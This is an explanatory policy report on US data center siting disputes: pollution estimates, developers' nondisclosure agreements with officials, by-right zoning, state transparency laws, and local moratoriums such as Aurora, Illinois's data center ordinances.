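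The Virginia estimate assumes that the generators emit 10% of what their permits allow. For a permit based on 500 hours a year, that means 50 hours, several times the typical use that JLARC reported. JLARC concluded in the same month that limited use and existing rules kept most of the harm from generators in check. The national total depends on how fast data centers grow and how clean the grid becomes, both of which were uncertain in 2024. Google objected that the method does not count the clean power companies buy. The objection is fair if the purchases lead to new wind or solar farms that replace fossil fuel, but a contract with a distant solar farm may not reduce pollution for people who live near a gas plant.

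Later modeling of xAI's 41 permanent turbines predicted that they would raise PM2.5 by up to 0.5 micrograms per cubic meter in the worst-affected communities and cause $30 million to $44 million in health damages a year, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *New study finds proposed xAI gas plant could worsen regional air pollution* (2026). The center commissioned the study while opposing the permit.

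The center compares the added risk of death in those communities to the average American's risk of dying in a drunk-driving crash. The comparison is reasonable, because large studies link each extra microgram of PM2.5 per cubic meter to roughly 0.6% to 0.8% more deaths, so half a microgram would add 0.3% to 0.4%. In a population where about 900 of every 100,000 people die each year, that is about three more deaths per 100,000, while drunk driving kills three to four per 100,000. Most people in the region would face a smaller increase, and the total damages correspond to a few early deaths a year.

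Jaricus Whitlock, who heads Mississippi's air division, said modeling that the EPA had also reviewed showed that the area would stay within national standards, Our Tupelo reported. This finding and the health study's can both be true, because the state checked whether pollution would cross a legal limit, while the study counted harm at every level, since researchers have found no level of PM2.5 that is clearly safe. WBUR cites a Harvard estimate that a Virginia data center that obeyed the state's air rules could still cause up to $99 million in health damages a year.

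## How projects win approval before the public hears of them

Developers often spend a year or more choosing a site, signing non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) with officials and arranging land and power before the public gets formal notice of a data center. That notice usually comes when the project needs a rezoning or a special permit. Where the zoning already allows data centers, the public may get no notice. Reporters and researchers found NDAs in more than half of the places or projects they checked in Virginia, Minnesota and Wisconsin. Many projects still go through full hearings, and councils have rejected some.

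### The usual order of events

Developers typically ask officials to sign NDAs while they are still considering land and before they file any application, according to Bisnow, a real estate news site. The steps in the table often overlap, and some projects skip one or two.

| Step | What happens | What the public can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Site search | A developer compares sites, often under a code name or through a shell company | Nothing |
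| NDAs | Officials sign so they can learn who is asking and what the project is | Nothing, unless someone requests the records |
| Land | The developer buys land, or options to buy it later at a set price | A deed, once a sale goes through |
| Utility talks | Utilities study whether they can supply enough power and water | Nothing |
| Zoning application | The developer asks for a rezoning or special permit, if it needs one | The first formal notice |
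| Tax agreement | Officials negotiate tax breaks | A meeting agenda, shortly before the vote |
| Hearing and vote | Residents speak and the council decides | The application and staff reports |

Illinois and Massachusetts generally require about two weeks' notice of a zoning hearing, so residents may have two weeks to study a project that officials have known about for a year.

In Hermantown, Minnesota, city leaders were privately discussing a data center by September 2024, under the code name Project Loon. Over the next year the city changed its land use plans and began an environmental review, but it would not tell neighbors that the project was a data center, according to the Minnesota Star Tribune's *NDAs, code names and shell companies* (2025). Internal emails confirmed that it was after an environmental group filed a records request. Documents showing the size of the campus came out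 only days before a rezoning vote in October 2025, according to Levy's *Angry town halls nationwide find a new villain* (2026).

Residents of Boyce, Louisiana, were told about their data center even later. State officials signed NDAs with the developer, Applied Digital, in December 2024, and members of a local development board did so in January 2026. The board approved the $3.6 billion project on April 23 at a public meeting, with little discussion. The state announced the deal in May and a town hall followed in June, according to Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026). Residents had heard rumors since late 2025, but officials would not confirm them.

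People can learn very little about a project even when officials vote on it in public. Rosemount, Minnesota, approved a development plan and a rezoning for "Project Bigfoot" without saying publicly that it was a data center. Meta was behind the project and worked through a firm called Jimnist LLC.

### By-right approval in West Chicago

Under by-right approval, the council has no say over a project that fits the zoning. Other uses may need a special-use permit, which requires a hearing. The council can refuse the permit or attach conditions, such as a noise limit.

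In November 2024, West Chicago's previous council amended the code to allow data centers in the manufacturing zone. The code already allowed them in the airport zone. Colovore's site on West Washington Street is in the manufacturing zone, so the company needed building permits but no special-use permit, and the council never voted on the project. Council member Julieta Alcántar-Garcia learned of it from the company's request for a state generator permit, 60185 reported.

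A ban on NDAs would have made no difference, because none of this required a secret deal. Changes to a zoning code normally get a public hearing, so residents' chance to object came in 2024. But the council was then deciding on a rule for every site in the zone, and a neighbor who read the notice might not have guessed what it would mean for West Washington Street.

By-right zoning helps property owners because they know in advance what they may build and don't depend on how a council votes. It works best if the rules already deal with the likely problems, which West Chicago's rules did not.

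Nearby towns had similar rules. A spokesman for the developer Karis Critical told the Daily Herald that Aurora had permitted data centers as warehouses, without public hearings, and had "little or no legal authority" to refuse them or set conditions. He argued that Naperville did not need a moratorium because a 2023 zoning change let the city impose conditions on any data center. In Sugar Grove, developers have been able to build by right in certain districts since 2022, according to The Real Deal (2026). Village President Sue Stillwell wanted a moratorium so that officials could not be left out of decisions, but the trustees did not endorse one.

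### What residents knew in Champaign County, Westfield and Montgomery County

Champaign County's board acted earlier than West Chicago's council, before any developer had applied. Residents knew that companies had made "serious" inquiries, including one for about 300 acres southwest of Champaign, but not which companies or exactly where. John Hall, the county's planning and zoning director, said he had signed no NDA, but he would not name the company interested in land near Rising Road unless it applied, because the name was not "public information", according to CU-CitizenAccess' *Champaign County put brakes on “mystery” data centers* (2026). Andrew Rehn, a member of the county's data center task force, confirmed that nobody had told the task force the name either.

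Hall's position is defensible, since many inquiries come to nothing and naming a company could start a fight over a project that never existed. The task force could write zoning rules without company names, but it needed to know the likely projects' size and their water and power use. An official could share those figures without identifying anyone.

Servistar's project in Westfield was public by July, and Andy Montanaro was more worried about what the city might promise next. He asked the council to write a ban on nondisclosure agreements into the moratorium, and asked the council, the mayor and every city agency to disclose all commitments they made about data centers. He also asked about any agreements already in force. Council President John Beltrandi said he couldn't answer during public participation, The Reminder reported, and the council passed the moratorium without taking up Montanaro's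 amendment.

The Montgomery County Civic Federation complained that neighborhoods see major proposals too late to influence decisions. It also said developers should not be able to withhold a project's resource use or public costs as "proprietary". Gannon told the county council that the planning department was already reviewing the Dickerson campus under a process designed for cable communications, although the county had no rules for data centers. In this case the complaint reached the council in time, because Dickerson had no building permits when the July pause passed.

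### How common NDAs are

The Minnesota Star Tribune asked every Minnesota city with a known data center proposal whether anyone in its government had signed a nondisclosure agreement (NDA). In eight of the 12 cities, someone had. In Wisconsin, NDAs covered four of seven major projects, and some officials knew of a project more than a year before the public did, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Lawmakers Move To Ban Data Center Gag Orders On Local Officials* (2026).

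The highest rate comes from Virginia, where the sociologist Eric Bonds and a research partner found NDAs in 25 of 31 cases in 2025. Michigan Public says the cases were projects. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says they were localities with an existing, approved or proposed data center in its policy guide *Ban the Use of Nondisclosure Agreements in Data Center Development Deals*. The guide is probably right, because it cites the researchers' own article.

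Other counts show that NDAs are widespread but don't give a rate. *Data center developers are pushing Pa. government officials to sign secrecy agreements* (Huangpu, 2026) reports that records requests in Pennsylvania turned up at least eight NDAs that township, county and state officials had signed for data center projects. In Louisiana, reporters found at least 54 that elected officials had signed since early 2024. The Louisiana agreements covered many kinds of business projects, which supports the industry's point that NDAs are not unique to data centers.

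These counts may be too low, because they include only agreements that officials admitted to or that public records laws cover. NAIOP, a trade association for commercial real estate developers, published advice from two lawyers who note that a company can sometimes negotiate instead through a chamber of commerce, which may not be subject to those laws.

An NDA doesn't always hide much. Larry Padora, who chairs the commissioners of Schuylkill County, Pennsylvania, signed one after the county's lawyer told the company that the state's transparency laws would make it pointless. Padora said the only confidential fact he learned was that Amazon would use the site, which everyone knew once the deed was recorded. Amazon's agreement with Pennsylvania's economic development secretary was broader, covering anything that "reasonably should be considered as confidential", so an official can't be sure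 what he may say.

### Which details developers have good reason to withhold

Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, says that if others learn a company is looking at a site, land prices can rise and competitors can work out its business plan. Wes Cummins, Applied Digital's chief executive, says his company uses NDAs mainly because of securities law. A new campus can move the share price, and an NDA keeps officials from unknowingly breaking insider trading rules. Lawyers writing for NAIOP also cite tax negotiations and electricity and water use as reasons for NDAs, and note that some states let public bodies keep details of sensitive infrastructure confidential.

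Most of these reasons justify secrecy about particular details for a limited time.

| Detail | Reason to withhold it | When the reason ends |
|---|---|---|
| Exact parcels | Owners would raise their prices | When the developer owns the land or has options on it |
| Company's name | Rivals and investors could act on the news | Usually by the zoning application |
| Total water and power use | Rivals could estimate the site's capacity | When officials have to judge the project |
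| Tax breaks | Other bidders could use the figures | Before the council votes |
| Security systems and cable routes | Attackers could use them | It continues |
| Server designs | They may be trade secrets | It continues |

Land prices are a strong argument for secrecy at first, because an owner who knows that a very rich company needs a particular field can hold out for far more than its value as farmland. Once the developer has an option to buy at a fixed price, publicity adds little to the cost of that parcel. Publicity doesn't always stop purchases either. Thor Equities bought nearly 100 acres near Urbana, Ohio, for about $3.4 million in June 2026, after months of protests against its plans.

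Cummins's reason is plausible for a company the size of Applied Digital and a $3.6 billion campus. It is weaker for Amazon or Google, since one more site is less likely to matter to their investors, and it doesn't apply to a developer with no publicly traded shares or bonds. It also no longer holds once the company announces the project. Applied Digital told North Dakota lawmakers that its NDA there lasted about six weeks and ended as the project entered permitting. In Louisiana, about 17 months passed between the first NDAs and the announcement.

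Security is a good reason to withhold a building's wiring plans and camera positions, but not its daily water use or the noise of its chillers. A town needs the water figure to judge whether its supply is adequate. Competition is a better argument for withholding these numbers, because a rival could use them to estimate how many servers the site will hold, but developers have released such figures without obvious harm. The Minnesota developer Oppidan, for example, published estimates of its projects' energy and water use.

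Secrecy about tax breaks mainly helps the company in its negotiations. The Uptime Institute, which advises data center operators, reports in *Community backlash forces operators to rethink NDA use* (2026) that NDAs and shell companies can help developers get better deals on land and subsidies, or play one location off against another. Annie Harala, who chairs the board of the county that includes Hermantown, signed an NDA in the hope of bringing growth to the region. She later said such agreements pit counties against each other and that she would probably not sign another.

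Sometimes the developer has not yet chosen the company that will use the site. The lawyer for a 1.4-million-square-foot project in Limerick Township, Pennsylvania, said several companies were interested and that the developer would choose one only after winning approval. A council can still ask for the maximum power and water that any company moving in would use, and the maximum noise it would make.

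Officials who defend nondisclosure agreements say they would learn nothing without them. Susan Bourgeois, Louisiana's economic development secretary, argues that the agreements let the state bring more people into the talks. That may be true, but the people who join cannot tell their constituents what they learn.

Some large projects have also gone ahead without NDAs. Chaska, Minnesota, refused to sign one, and the developer CloudHQ stayed in talks and won preliminary approval for 1.5 million square feet. West Feliciana Parish, Louisiana, made a $10 billion deal without any NDAs and posted the water, power and land agreements on its website. Residents there can read the terms but still worry about water, noise and tax breaks. Microsoft has pledged to stop requiring NDAs from local governments. These examples don't show that refusing is without risk, because there is no record when a developer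 quietly goes to the next county.

### Laws of 2025 and 2026

A state law limiting NDAs could protect towns that refuse secrecy from losing projects to neighbors that accept it. Lawmakers in more than a dozen states have proposed such limits for data centers, but only Delaware's legislature had passed a bill by late August 2026, according to Miller (2026) in *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success*. The bill would bar state agencies, counties and municipalities from signing NDAs that hide information about data centers of 100 MW or more, and would void such agreements. The House gave it final passage on June 24 by 37 votes to 3, according to LegiScan's *DE SB312* (2026). The threshold is high enough to exclude a 50 MW project, which could still be the largest building in a small town.

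Florida shortened the period of secrecy instead. Under the Florida Legislature's *An act relating to data centers* (2026), a company that asks in writing can have an economic development agency keep its plans confidential for 12 months. Data centers, unlike other businesses, cannot request another 12 months. An earlier Senate version would have banned NDAs. According to Route Fifty's *Florida has a new law regulating AI data centers* (2026), Governor Ron DeSantis wanted stricter transparency rules, and the Senate was willing to pass them but the House was not.

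The Florida law does more for openness through its water rules, which took effect in July. A data center of 50 MW or more that wants at least 100,000 gallons a day under a state water permit must list all its sources and uses of water, and regulators cannot approve the permit without a hearing. California's new laws, signed on September 21, also require operators to disclose their water use, according to *Newsom Signs Seven New Laws Regulating Data Centers Amid Statewide Backlash* (Maxwell, 2026).

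In August, Pennsylvania Governor Josh Shapiro barred the agencies he oversees from signing NDAs on data center projects, but townships and counties can still sign them. The state House voted 171–31 for a bill that would limit a tax exemption to data centers that pledge not to use NDAs. The bill was waiting in the Senate in August.

Other proposals to restrict NDAs failed. Minnesota's Senate split 32–32 on a ban in 2025, and one senator who voted no said it unfairly singled out one industry. North Dakota's bill would have let agencies revoke a developer's permits over a forbidden NDA. Governor Kelly Armstrong said existing records laws already prevented such agreements and that it made no sense to punish a company for an official's violation (Beach, 2026, *North Dakota governor says data center transparency bill not needed*). Supporters replied that breaking those laws had almost no consequences.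 Senators rejected the bill 32–15 on September 3.

A ban on NDAs would also leave companies other ways to keep projects secret. Lawyers writing for NAIOP suggest that companies show officials documents in person or on a video call without giving them copies, so that there is no public record, or use a separate company to conceal their identity. Rules about what an application must contain are harder to avoid because they apply no matter how the earlier talks took place. In Pima County, Arizona, all NDAs expire 90 days before a public body votes, and the county must then disclose every detail, according to the AI Now Institute's *Ban Nondisclosure Agreements (NDAs) in Economic Development*.

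### When hearings change the outcome

Many projects do face a full public review, and some are rejected or withdrawn. Naperville's City Council rejected the Karis Critical data center two months after the city's planning commission had backed it 8–1, Fox 32 Chicago reported. In March 2026, a developer withdrew plans for a 50 MW site in Lisle, Illinois, because of opposition. The same week, Yorkville approved a 17-million-square-foot campus, according to The Real Deal's *Chicago suburban data center divide* (2026).

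Developers in Matthews, North Carolina, withdrew a project that would have funded half the city's budget after Mayor John Higdon told them the council would reject it unanimously. Developers in Indiana lost rezoning petitions for more than a dozen projects, by one campaigner's count. Levy also cites the research project Data Center Watch, which found that opposition blocked or delayed 20 proposals worth $98 billion from April to June 2025, two-thirds of those it was tracking. Developers probably lose less often than that share suggests, because it includes delays.

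Most of these councils had the power to refuse because the developer needed something from them, usually a rezoning. Urbana, Ohio, gave up that power in 2025, when it changed its code to allow data centers in its light manufacturing district. Thor Equities and its partners spent two years buying land south of the city. After residents repeatedly filled the chamber, the council voted unanimously in June 2026 to restore the old code, according to Peak of Ohio's *Urbana City Council reverses data center zoning change* (2026). Buying land does not usually create a vested right to build on it, so the reversal may have come in time to stop the project. West Chicago's council could not stop Colovore this way because the company already had its permits.

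## What a local pause can change

A pause gives a town or county time to write new rules before more data centers arrive under the old ones. Those rules can cover distance from homes, noise, cooling water, generators and public hearings, but they have almost no effect on regional power prices. Aurora, Illinois, has completed this process, pausing data centers in September 2025 and passing four ordinances in March 2026. The pauses that councils adopted in July 2026 were all still in effect in early December.

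### What a town can set for each concern

State Senator Katie Fry Hester, who led Maryland's legislation on data centers, told Inside Climate News that counties have authority over land and noise and may set tougher limits than the state does. The table shows roughly the extent of local power, which varies by state.

| Concern | What a town or county can often set | What stays out of its reach |
|---|---|---|
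| Noise | Distance from homes, decibel limits, tests before opening | Most sites that already have permits |
| Water | Type of cooling, limits on use, terms of supply from a city utility | Wells across the border |
| Air | Distance, type of generator, hours for tests | State air permits, exhaust from distant power plants |
| Public input | A hearing and vote on each project, facts every applicant must disclose | Talks between developers and state officials |
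| Power bills | Efficiency, batteries or solar panels on site | Wholesale prices, regional power lines, most retail rates |

A town can write all of these rules without a pause. A pause matters because drafting takes months, and developers who expect stricter rules have a reason to apply before the rules change. In Aurora, developers filed two applications just before the moratorium took effect, according to The Real Deal's *Suburban pushback slows Chicago's data center boom* (2025).

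Krystal Oriadha, who sponsored Prince George's County's pause, warned that parts of the data center boom are beyond the power of counties or even states. The July capacity auction supports that view. PJM bought 6,831 MW less than it needed, and the price hit its cap of $325 per megawatt-day. If PJM's forecast had included the 820 MW campus at Landover Mall and the 360 MW campus at Dickerson, and the two counties' pauses had removed both, PJM would have needed about 1,100 MW less capacity. It would still have been about 5,700 MW short, and the price would have stayed at the cap.

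### Aurora's four ordinances

Aurora's council approved its pause by 10 votes to 1. The Real Deal's *Moratorium on data centers to give Aurora time to draft rules* (2025) reports that the pause covered new data centers, new warehouses and expansions of existing ones, but not projects that developers had already filed. Aurora included warehouses because its zoning code treated data centers as warehouses. Developers could still apply during the pause, provided their projects complied with any later rules.

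The pause was due to expire on March 23, 2026. City staff invoked a 30-day extension in case the council needed more time, but the council passed the four ordinances the next day, according to the City of Aurora's *City Council Approves Regulations on Data Centers* (2026). One ordinance sets zoning rules for data centers, and another covers their operation, yearly reports and the privacy of biometric data such as fingerprints. The other two cover warehouses and the building code.

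| Subject | Rule for new data centers |
|---|---|
| Approval | Public hearing and council vote; notice online, in newspapers and by mail |
| Distance from homes, schools and hospitals | 1,500 feet for rooftop chillers; 1,000 feet for chillers and generators on the ground; no rooftop generators |
| Noise at the property line | 56 dBA by day, 46 dBA at night |
| Water | No evaporative cooling; at most 0.2 liters of drinking water per kilowatt-hour of server electricity |
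| Energy | Total use of at most 1.2 times what the servers use; no small nuclear reactors |
| Power on site | Renewables equal to 25% of peak demand, or batteries that can supply 50% of it for 15 minutes |
| Generators | Strictest federal emission standard (Tier 4); tests on weekdays from 9 to 5, at most two at a time |
| Disclosure | Yearly public reports on energy, water and noise |

Most of these rules appear in the City of Aurora's *New Data Center and Warehouse Regulations*, which summarizes what the council passed. The energy ratio and the Tier 4 requirement come from the City of Aurora's March 13 draft zoning text (2026), and the hours for generator tests come from its *Proposed Changes to Data Center Requirements* (2026). The final versions may differ, as the council lowered the March 13 draft's noise limits of 59 and 49 dBA by 3 dB each.

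**Noise.** The noise limit is probably harder to meet than the distance rule. At 1,500 feet, the 20 chillers from the earlier noise example would still produce about 48 dBA, over the night limit. Because the limit applies at the property line, a developer may need quieter equipment or walls in addition to the required distance. The draft requires a week of background measurements before construction. After construction, an engineer chosen by the city measures the noise at the developer's expense, and the data center cannot open until the city accepts the results.

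**Water.** Aurora's draft limit would allow a data center with 100 MW of servers to use up to about 127,000 gallons of drinking water a day, roughly a tenth of what full evaporative cooling would need. The draft sets no separate maximum for the hottest day, but it requires applicants to estimate their peak daily demand, so the council would have that estimate before voting.

The energy limit in Aurora's draft rules out the easiest way to save water, which is to use much more electricity. In the Michigan model by Alston and colleagues, the design with air-cooled chillers used 2.3 times as much electricity as its servers alone, nearly double what the draft allows. That model used worst-case values, and a site with dry coolers and servers that tolerate warm liquid could probably meet both the energy and water limits. But the energy limit is a ratio, so it doesn't cap a site's size, and a 500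 MW campus could comply as easily as a 50 MW one.

The rule on batteries will do little for household bills. A 100 MW data center could comply with 12.5 megawatt-hours of storage, enough to supply 50 MW for 15 minutes. This might help local wires and transformers through a short peak, but PJM's shortages can last for hours, so the batteries cannot replace a power plant. Developers could comply by installing 25 MW of solar panels instead, but the panels would take up more than 100 acres, so few developers in a built-up suburb are likely to choose them.

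### What Aurora's rules have changed so far

The rules do least for the people whose complaints led to them, because the five data centers already open and the five in development are exempt from the new design standards. Under the draft, an older site has to meet the standards only if its owner demolishes and rebuilds at least half of a building's footprint.

Existing sites have to follow the limits on generator tests and publish yearly figures. If the council kept the draft's dates, Aurora should publish its first full year of noise tests by June 2027. Those tests would provide independent daytime and nighttime readings from the CyrusOne campus.

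Residents who answered Aurora's survey doubted that fines would work, because a technology company could treat them as a cost of doing business. The city's March 18 proposal capped fines at $1,000 a day for each violation, or $365,000 a year. That is about a fifth of what Aurora's data centers paid in property taxes in 2024, and small compared with the cost of a large campus.

Aurora's rules may never apply to many new projects, because they come close to banning data centers on vacant land. John Curley, the city's chief development services officer, said very few parcels could meet the distance requirements unless a developer tore down existing buildings, according to The Real Deal's *Aurora passes stringent rules on future data center developments* (2026).

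Tracey Vacek, Aurora's planning and zoning director, said the rules the city wrote during its six-month pause had not kept data centers away and praised the developer Edged for its cooperation, according to IPM Newsroom's *In data center hubs Aurora and DeKalb, two different approaches*. Edged is adding electric vehicle chargers near its site as a community benefit. It is unclear whether Edged had to meet the new rules, and the council does not seem to have approved or rejected any project under them yet. Aurora's experience shows that six months can be long enough to write detailed rules, but it does not yet show how well they work.

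### Where the July pauses stood in early December

| Place | Length of pause | Ends, unless the council acts |
|---|---|---|
| West Chicago, Illinois | 180 days | January 2027 |
| Lansing, Michigan | 182 days | About January 25, 2027 |
| Westfield, Massachusetts | 365 days | July 2027 |
| Montgomery County, Maryland | 18 months | About January 2028 |
| Prince George's County, Maryland | Up to two years | July 2028 |

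**West Chicago** has the least time left. City staff were due to report back to the council in October, and residents could answer an online survey until August 26. Mayor Daniel Bovey said the city did not want to rule out data centers but had received an "explosion" of inquiries, the Daily Herald reported. If the pause ends before the council changes the code, data centers could again be built in the manufacturing zone without a hearing or council vote. Aurora's staff warned its council of the same outcome before the March vote.

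Montgomery County's council passed a zoning ban along with its pause. Fani-González and colleagues call the ban a "bridge" to permanent rules. If those rules are late, large data centers will remain illegal in the county, whereas in West Chicago they would become legal again.

Prince George's County had already tried a six-month pause in September 2025, according to the AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums*. Its task force's final report, delivered that November, recommended community input, zoning that keeps data centers away from neighborhoods, and community benefit agreements, in which a developer promises a community benefits such as money or jobs. The county still had no permanent rules when it adopted the longer pause in July, so a finished study does not guarantee that a council will act on it.

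Maryland's state study was supposed to help all of these counties. A 2025 law required two state agencies and the University of Maryland's business school to analyze the environmental, energy and economic effects of data centers, and legislative staff to combine their work into one report by September 1, 2026 (Maryland General Assembly, *Data Center Impact Analysis and Report*, 2025). It is unclear whether they met the deadline. Environmental groups were pressing for a statewide policy that month (Azhar, *Maryland Under Pressure as Local Moratoriums Supercharge Opposition to Data Centers*, 2026). Governor Wes Moore responded on September 23 with a plan for new rules but no statewide pause (Willis and Wintrode, *Facing data center backlash, Moore lays out a plan*, 2026).

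**Baltimore County** paused data centers for a year in February 2026, after a developer proposed a 150 MW site in Woodlawn. The county's Planning Board had until October 1 to study electricity and water use and to recommend zoning changes, suitable locations and ways to notify residents. It held one public meeting, in May, according to *Communities First, Not Big Tech*, a statement from the CCAN Action Fund, a climate group that took part. The outcome of the study is unclear. The council will need to act on it by February 2027 to have new rules in place before the pause ends.

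### Why Bloomington chose two more years

In central Illinois, Bloomington had draft rules ready in November but did not adopt them. Residents at the second of two long hearings generally opposed the draft and wanted a ban on hyperscale projects (Seils, 2026, *Bloomington's Planning Commission recommends extending data center moratorium by a year*). The planning commission recommended extending the moratorium by one year, but the City Council unanimously extended it by two years for projects that use more than 5 MW (Seils, 2026, *Bloomington extends data center moratorium by 2 years*).

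Aurora and Bloomington had both drafted rules during a pause, but the public reacted differently in each city. In Aurora, data centers were already operating and developers could build more without a hearing, so any new rules added restrictions. In Bloomington, many speakers saw the draft as permission for projects they did not want at all. Mayor Dan Brady said the city should use the extra time to write an ordinance and keep control of the issue (Seils, 2026, *Bloomington mayor says data center moratorium cannot be idle time*).

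Other councils have also chosen more time over permanent rules. In St. Cloud, Minnesota, about two dozen residents spoke against proposed rules at a five-hour meeting. The council rejected the rules 4–3 and turned to a one-year pause, according to MIX 94.9's *St. Cloud Council Votes 4-3 Against Data Center Rules, Eyes One-year Moratorium*. Normal, next to Bloomington, extended its pause in September, and Lexington, Kentucky, extended its pause through October 2027. Palm Springs, California, lengthened its pause to two years in total (Ramirez, 2026, *Palm Springs Extends Data Center Moratorium To 2 Years*).

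Long extensions carry a legal risk because courts in states that set no limit on a pause's length most often uphold pauses of six months to a year. A city that has already drafted rules may also find it harder to convince a judge that it needs two more years to write them. If a local government openly bans large data centers instead, developers at least know what is allowed. Groton, Connecticut, did this after its one-year pause and now bans data centers larger than 12,500 square feet.

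### Approved projects, neighboring towns and the courts

Construction can continue during a pause, as it did in Frederick County, Maryland, where developers bought 2,100 acres in 2021 for a data center campus called Quantum Frederick. County Executive Jessica Fitzwater stopped new permits and approvals from July 1, 2026, until the end of the year, but projects with earlier approvals went ahead. Fitzwater said the county had no way to revoke those approvals (Nachman, 2026, *Counties scramble to respond to data centers, setting moratoriums, a ban*).

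The AI Now Institute warns that developers may respond to a local pause by moving to a neighboring district with weaker rules, so it wants states to take a larger role. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year pause in June after Google proposed a $2 billion data center in neighboring Hermantown, Minnesota, according to Data Center Watch (2026), in *Briefing 09/24/2026*. The pause can keep similar projects out of Superior but has no force in Hermantown. Residents several miles from a data center usually don't hear it, but it can still affect them through a shared aquifer or electricity market.

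Courts can also limit what counties and voters do. In Montgomery County, Atmosphere has appealed the executive order that first paused data centers in June. Because the council later passed its own moratorium and zoning ban, overturning the order alone would not allow the Dickerson campus to proceed. In Frederick County, more than 20,000 people signed a petition for a referendum on the council's decision to enlarge the data center zone. Data center companies challenged the petition, and the Maryland Supreme Court ruled on June 30 that the question must stay off the ballot.

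### Pauses on state tax breaks

States can slow data centers without changing zoning by withholding tax breaks. Illinois offers them a sales tax exemption and construction tax credits. Governor JB Pritzker told the state's commerce department to stop processing new agreements from July 1, 2026, but the state still honors existing ones, according to DLA Piper (2026). Massachusetts has also paused its incentives.

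A pause on incentives applies across the whole state, so a developer cannot avoid it by moving to the next town. It still allows building, so a company that values a site enough can pay the full tax. The state then collects more revenue, but noise and water use stay the same.

Aurora's mayor, John Laesch, called the city's ordinances a "reasonable start" and wants Illinois to pass the POWER Act. Besides its rules on power, the stalled bill would require data centers to report their water use, pay into an environmental justice fund and sign community benefit agreements.

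### Whether the delay is worth its cost

In *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026), the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, argues that pauses may quiet local opposition for a time but do not solve the underlying problems. It says they will not slow the national momentum behind projects already under way or reduce demand for computing. Brookings says governments have to use the time to gather data, require companies to disclose more and negotiate with them. It also wants states to protect ratepayers with binding rules instead of companies' voluntary pledges.

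David Lapp, Maryland's People's Counsel, agrees that ratepayers need such rules but sees more value in delay. State and federal rules were still unfinished in July, and Lapp said any delay to a project "provides more time to lock in those protections". On this view, a county's pause can help its residents even if the county does nothing with it, because it gives state and federal officials time to finish the rules.

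Lapp's argument is strongest for the costs of local wires, which Maryland's Public Service Commission is working on. It is weaker for capacity and regional transmission, because most of the data centers driving those costs are outside Maryland, where a county's pause does not delay them. Montgomery County's pause lasts until about January 2028, which may be long enough for regulators to finish their work, but a 180-day pause probably is not.

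Some opponents of data centers distrust pauses for a different reason. Taylor Frazier McCollum, who started the petition against the Landover project, and Bryan Cornell, who campaigned in Harford County, told Nachman that a moratorium gives a county the chance to allow data centers later. Harford County skipped the pause and in June became the first county in Maryland to ban data centers. County Executive Bob Cassilly said the county had already studied the question and did not have enough electricity for hyperscale sites.

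Supporters of development think some places do not need a pause. In DeKalb, Illinois, City Manager Bill Nicklas said officials and developers deserved some trust, and that moratoriums simply stop development for a year or two. DeKalb has few special rules for data centers, and its Meta site is quiet, but the site covers 500 acres far from most homes, which would not be possible in a suburb like Aurora.

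Logan County, in central Illinois, had the clearest argument over money. Its board voted 6–4 in June for a 12-month pause, after the company Hut 8 had warned that a moratorium could end its proposed data center project. Board member Gil Turner said the county would have to raise taxes without the project, according to WAND's *Logan County approves 12-month moratorium for large-scale data centers*. One resident said they would rather pay more property tax, which stays in the community, than a higher electric bill to the utility Ameren.

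That choice may not be available. If Hut 8 builds elsewhere on the same grid, Logan County could lose the tax revenue and still pay higher wholesale prices, though it would avoid any noise or demand for local water. If the company waits out the pause, the county loses only a year or so of revenue and can negotiate with rules in place. Developers have a reason to exaggerate how likely they are to leave, and Hut 8 did not confirm after the vote that it was dropping the project.
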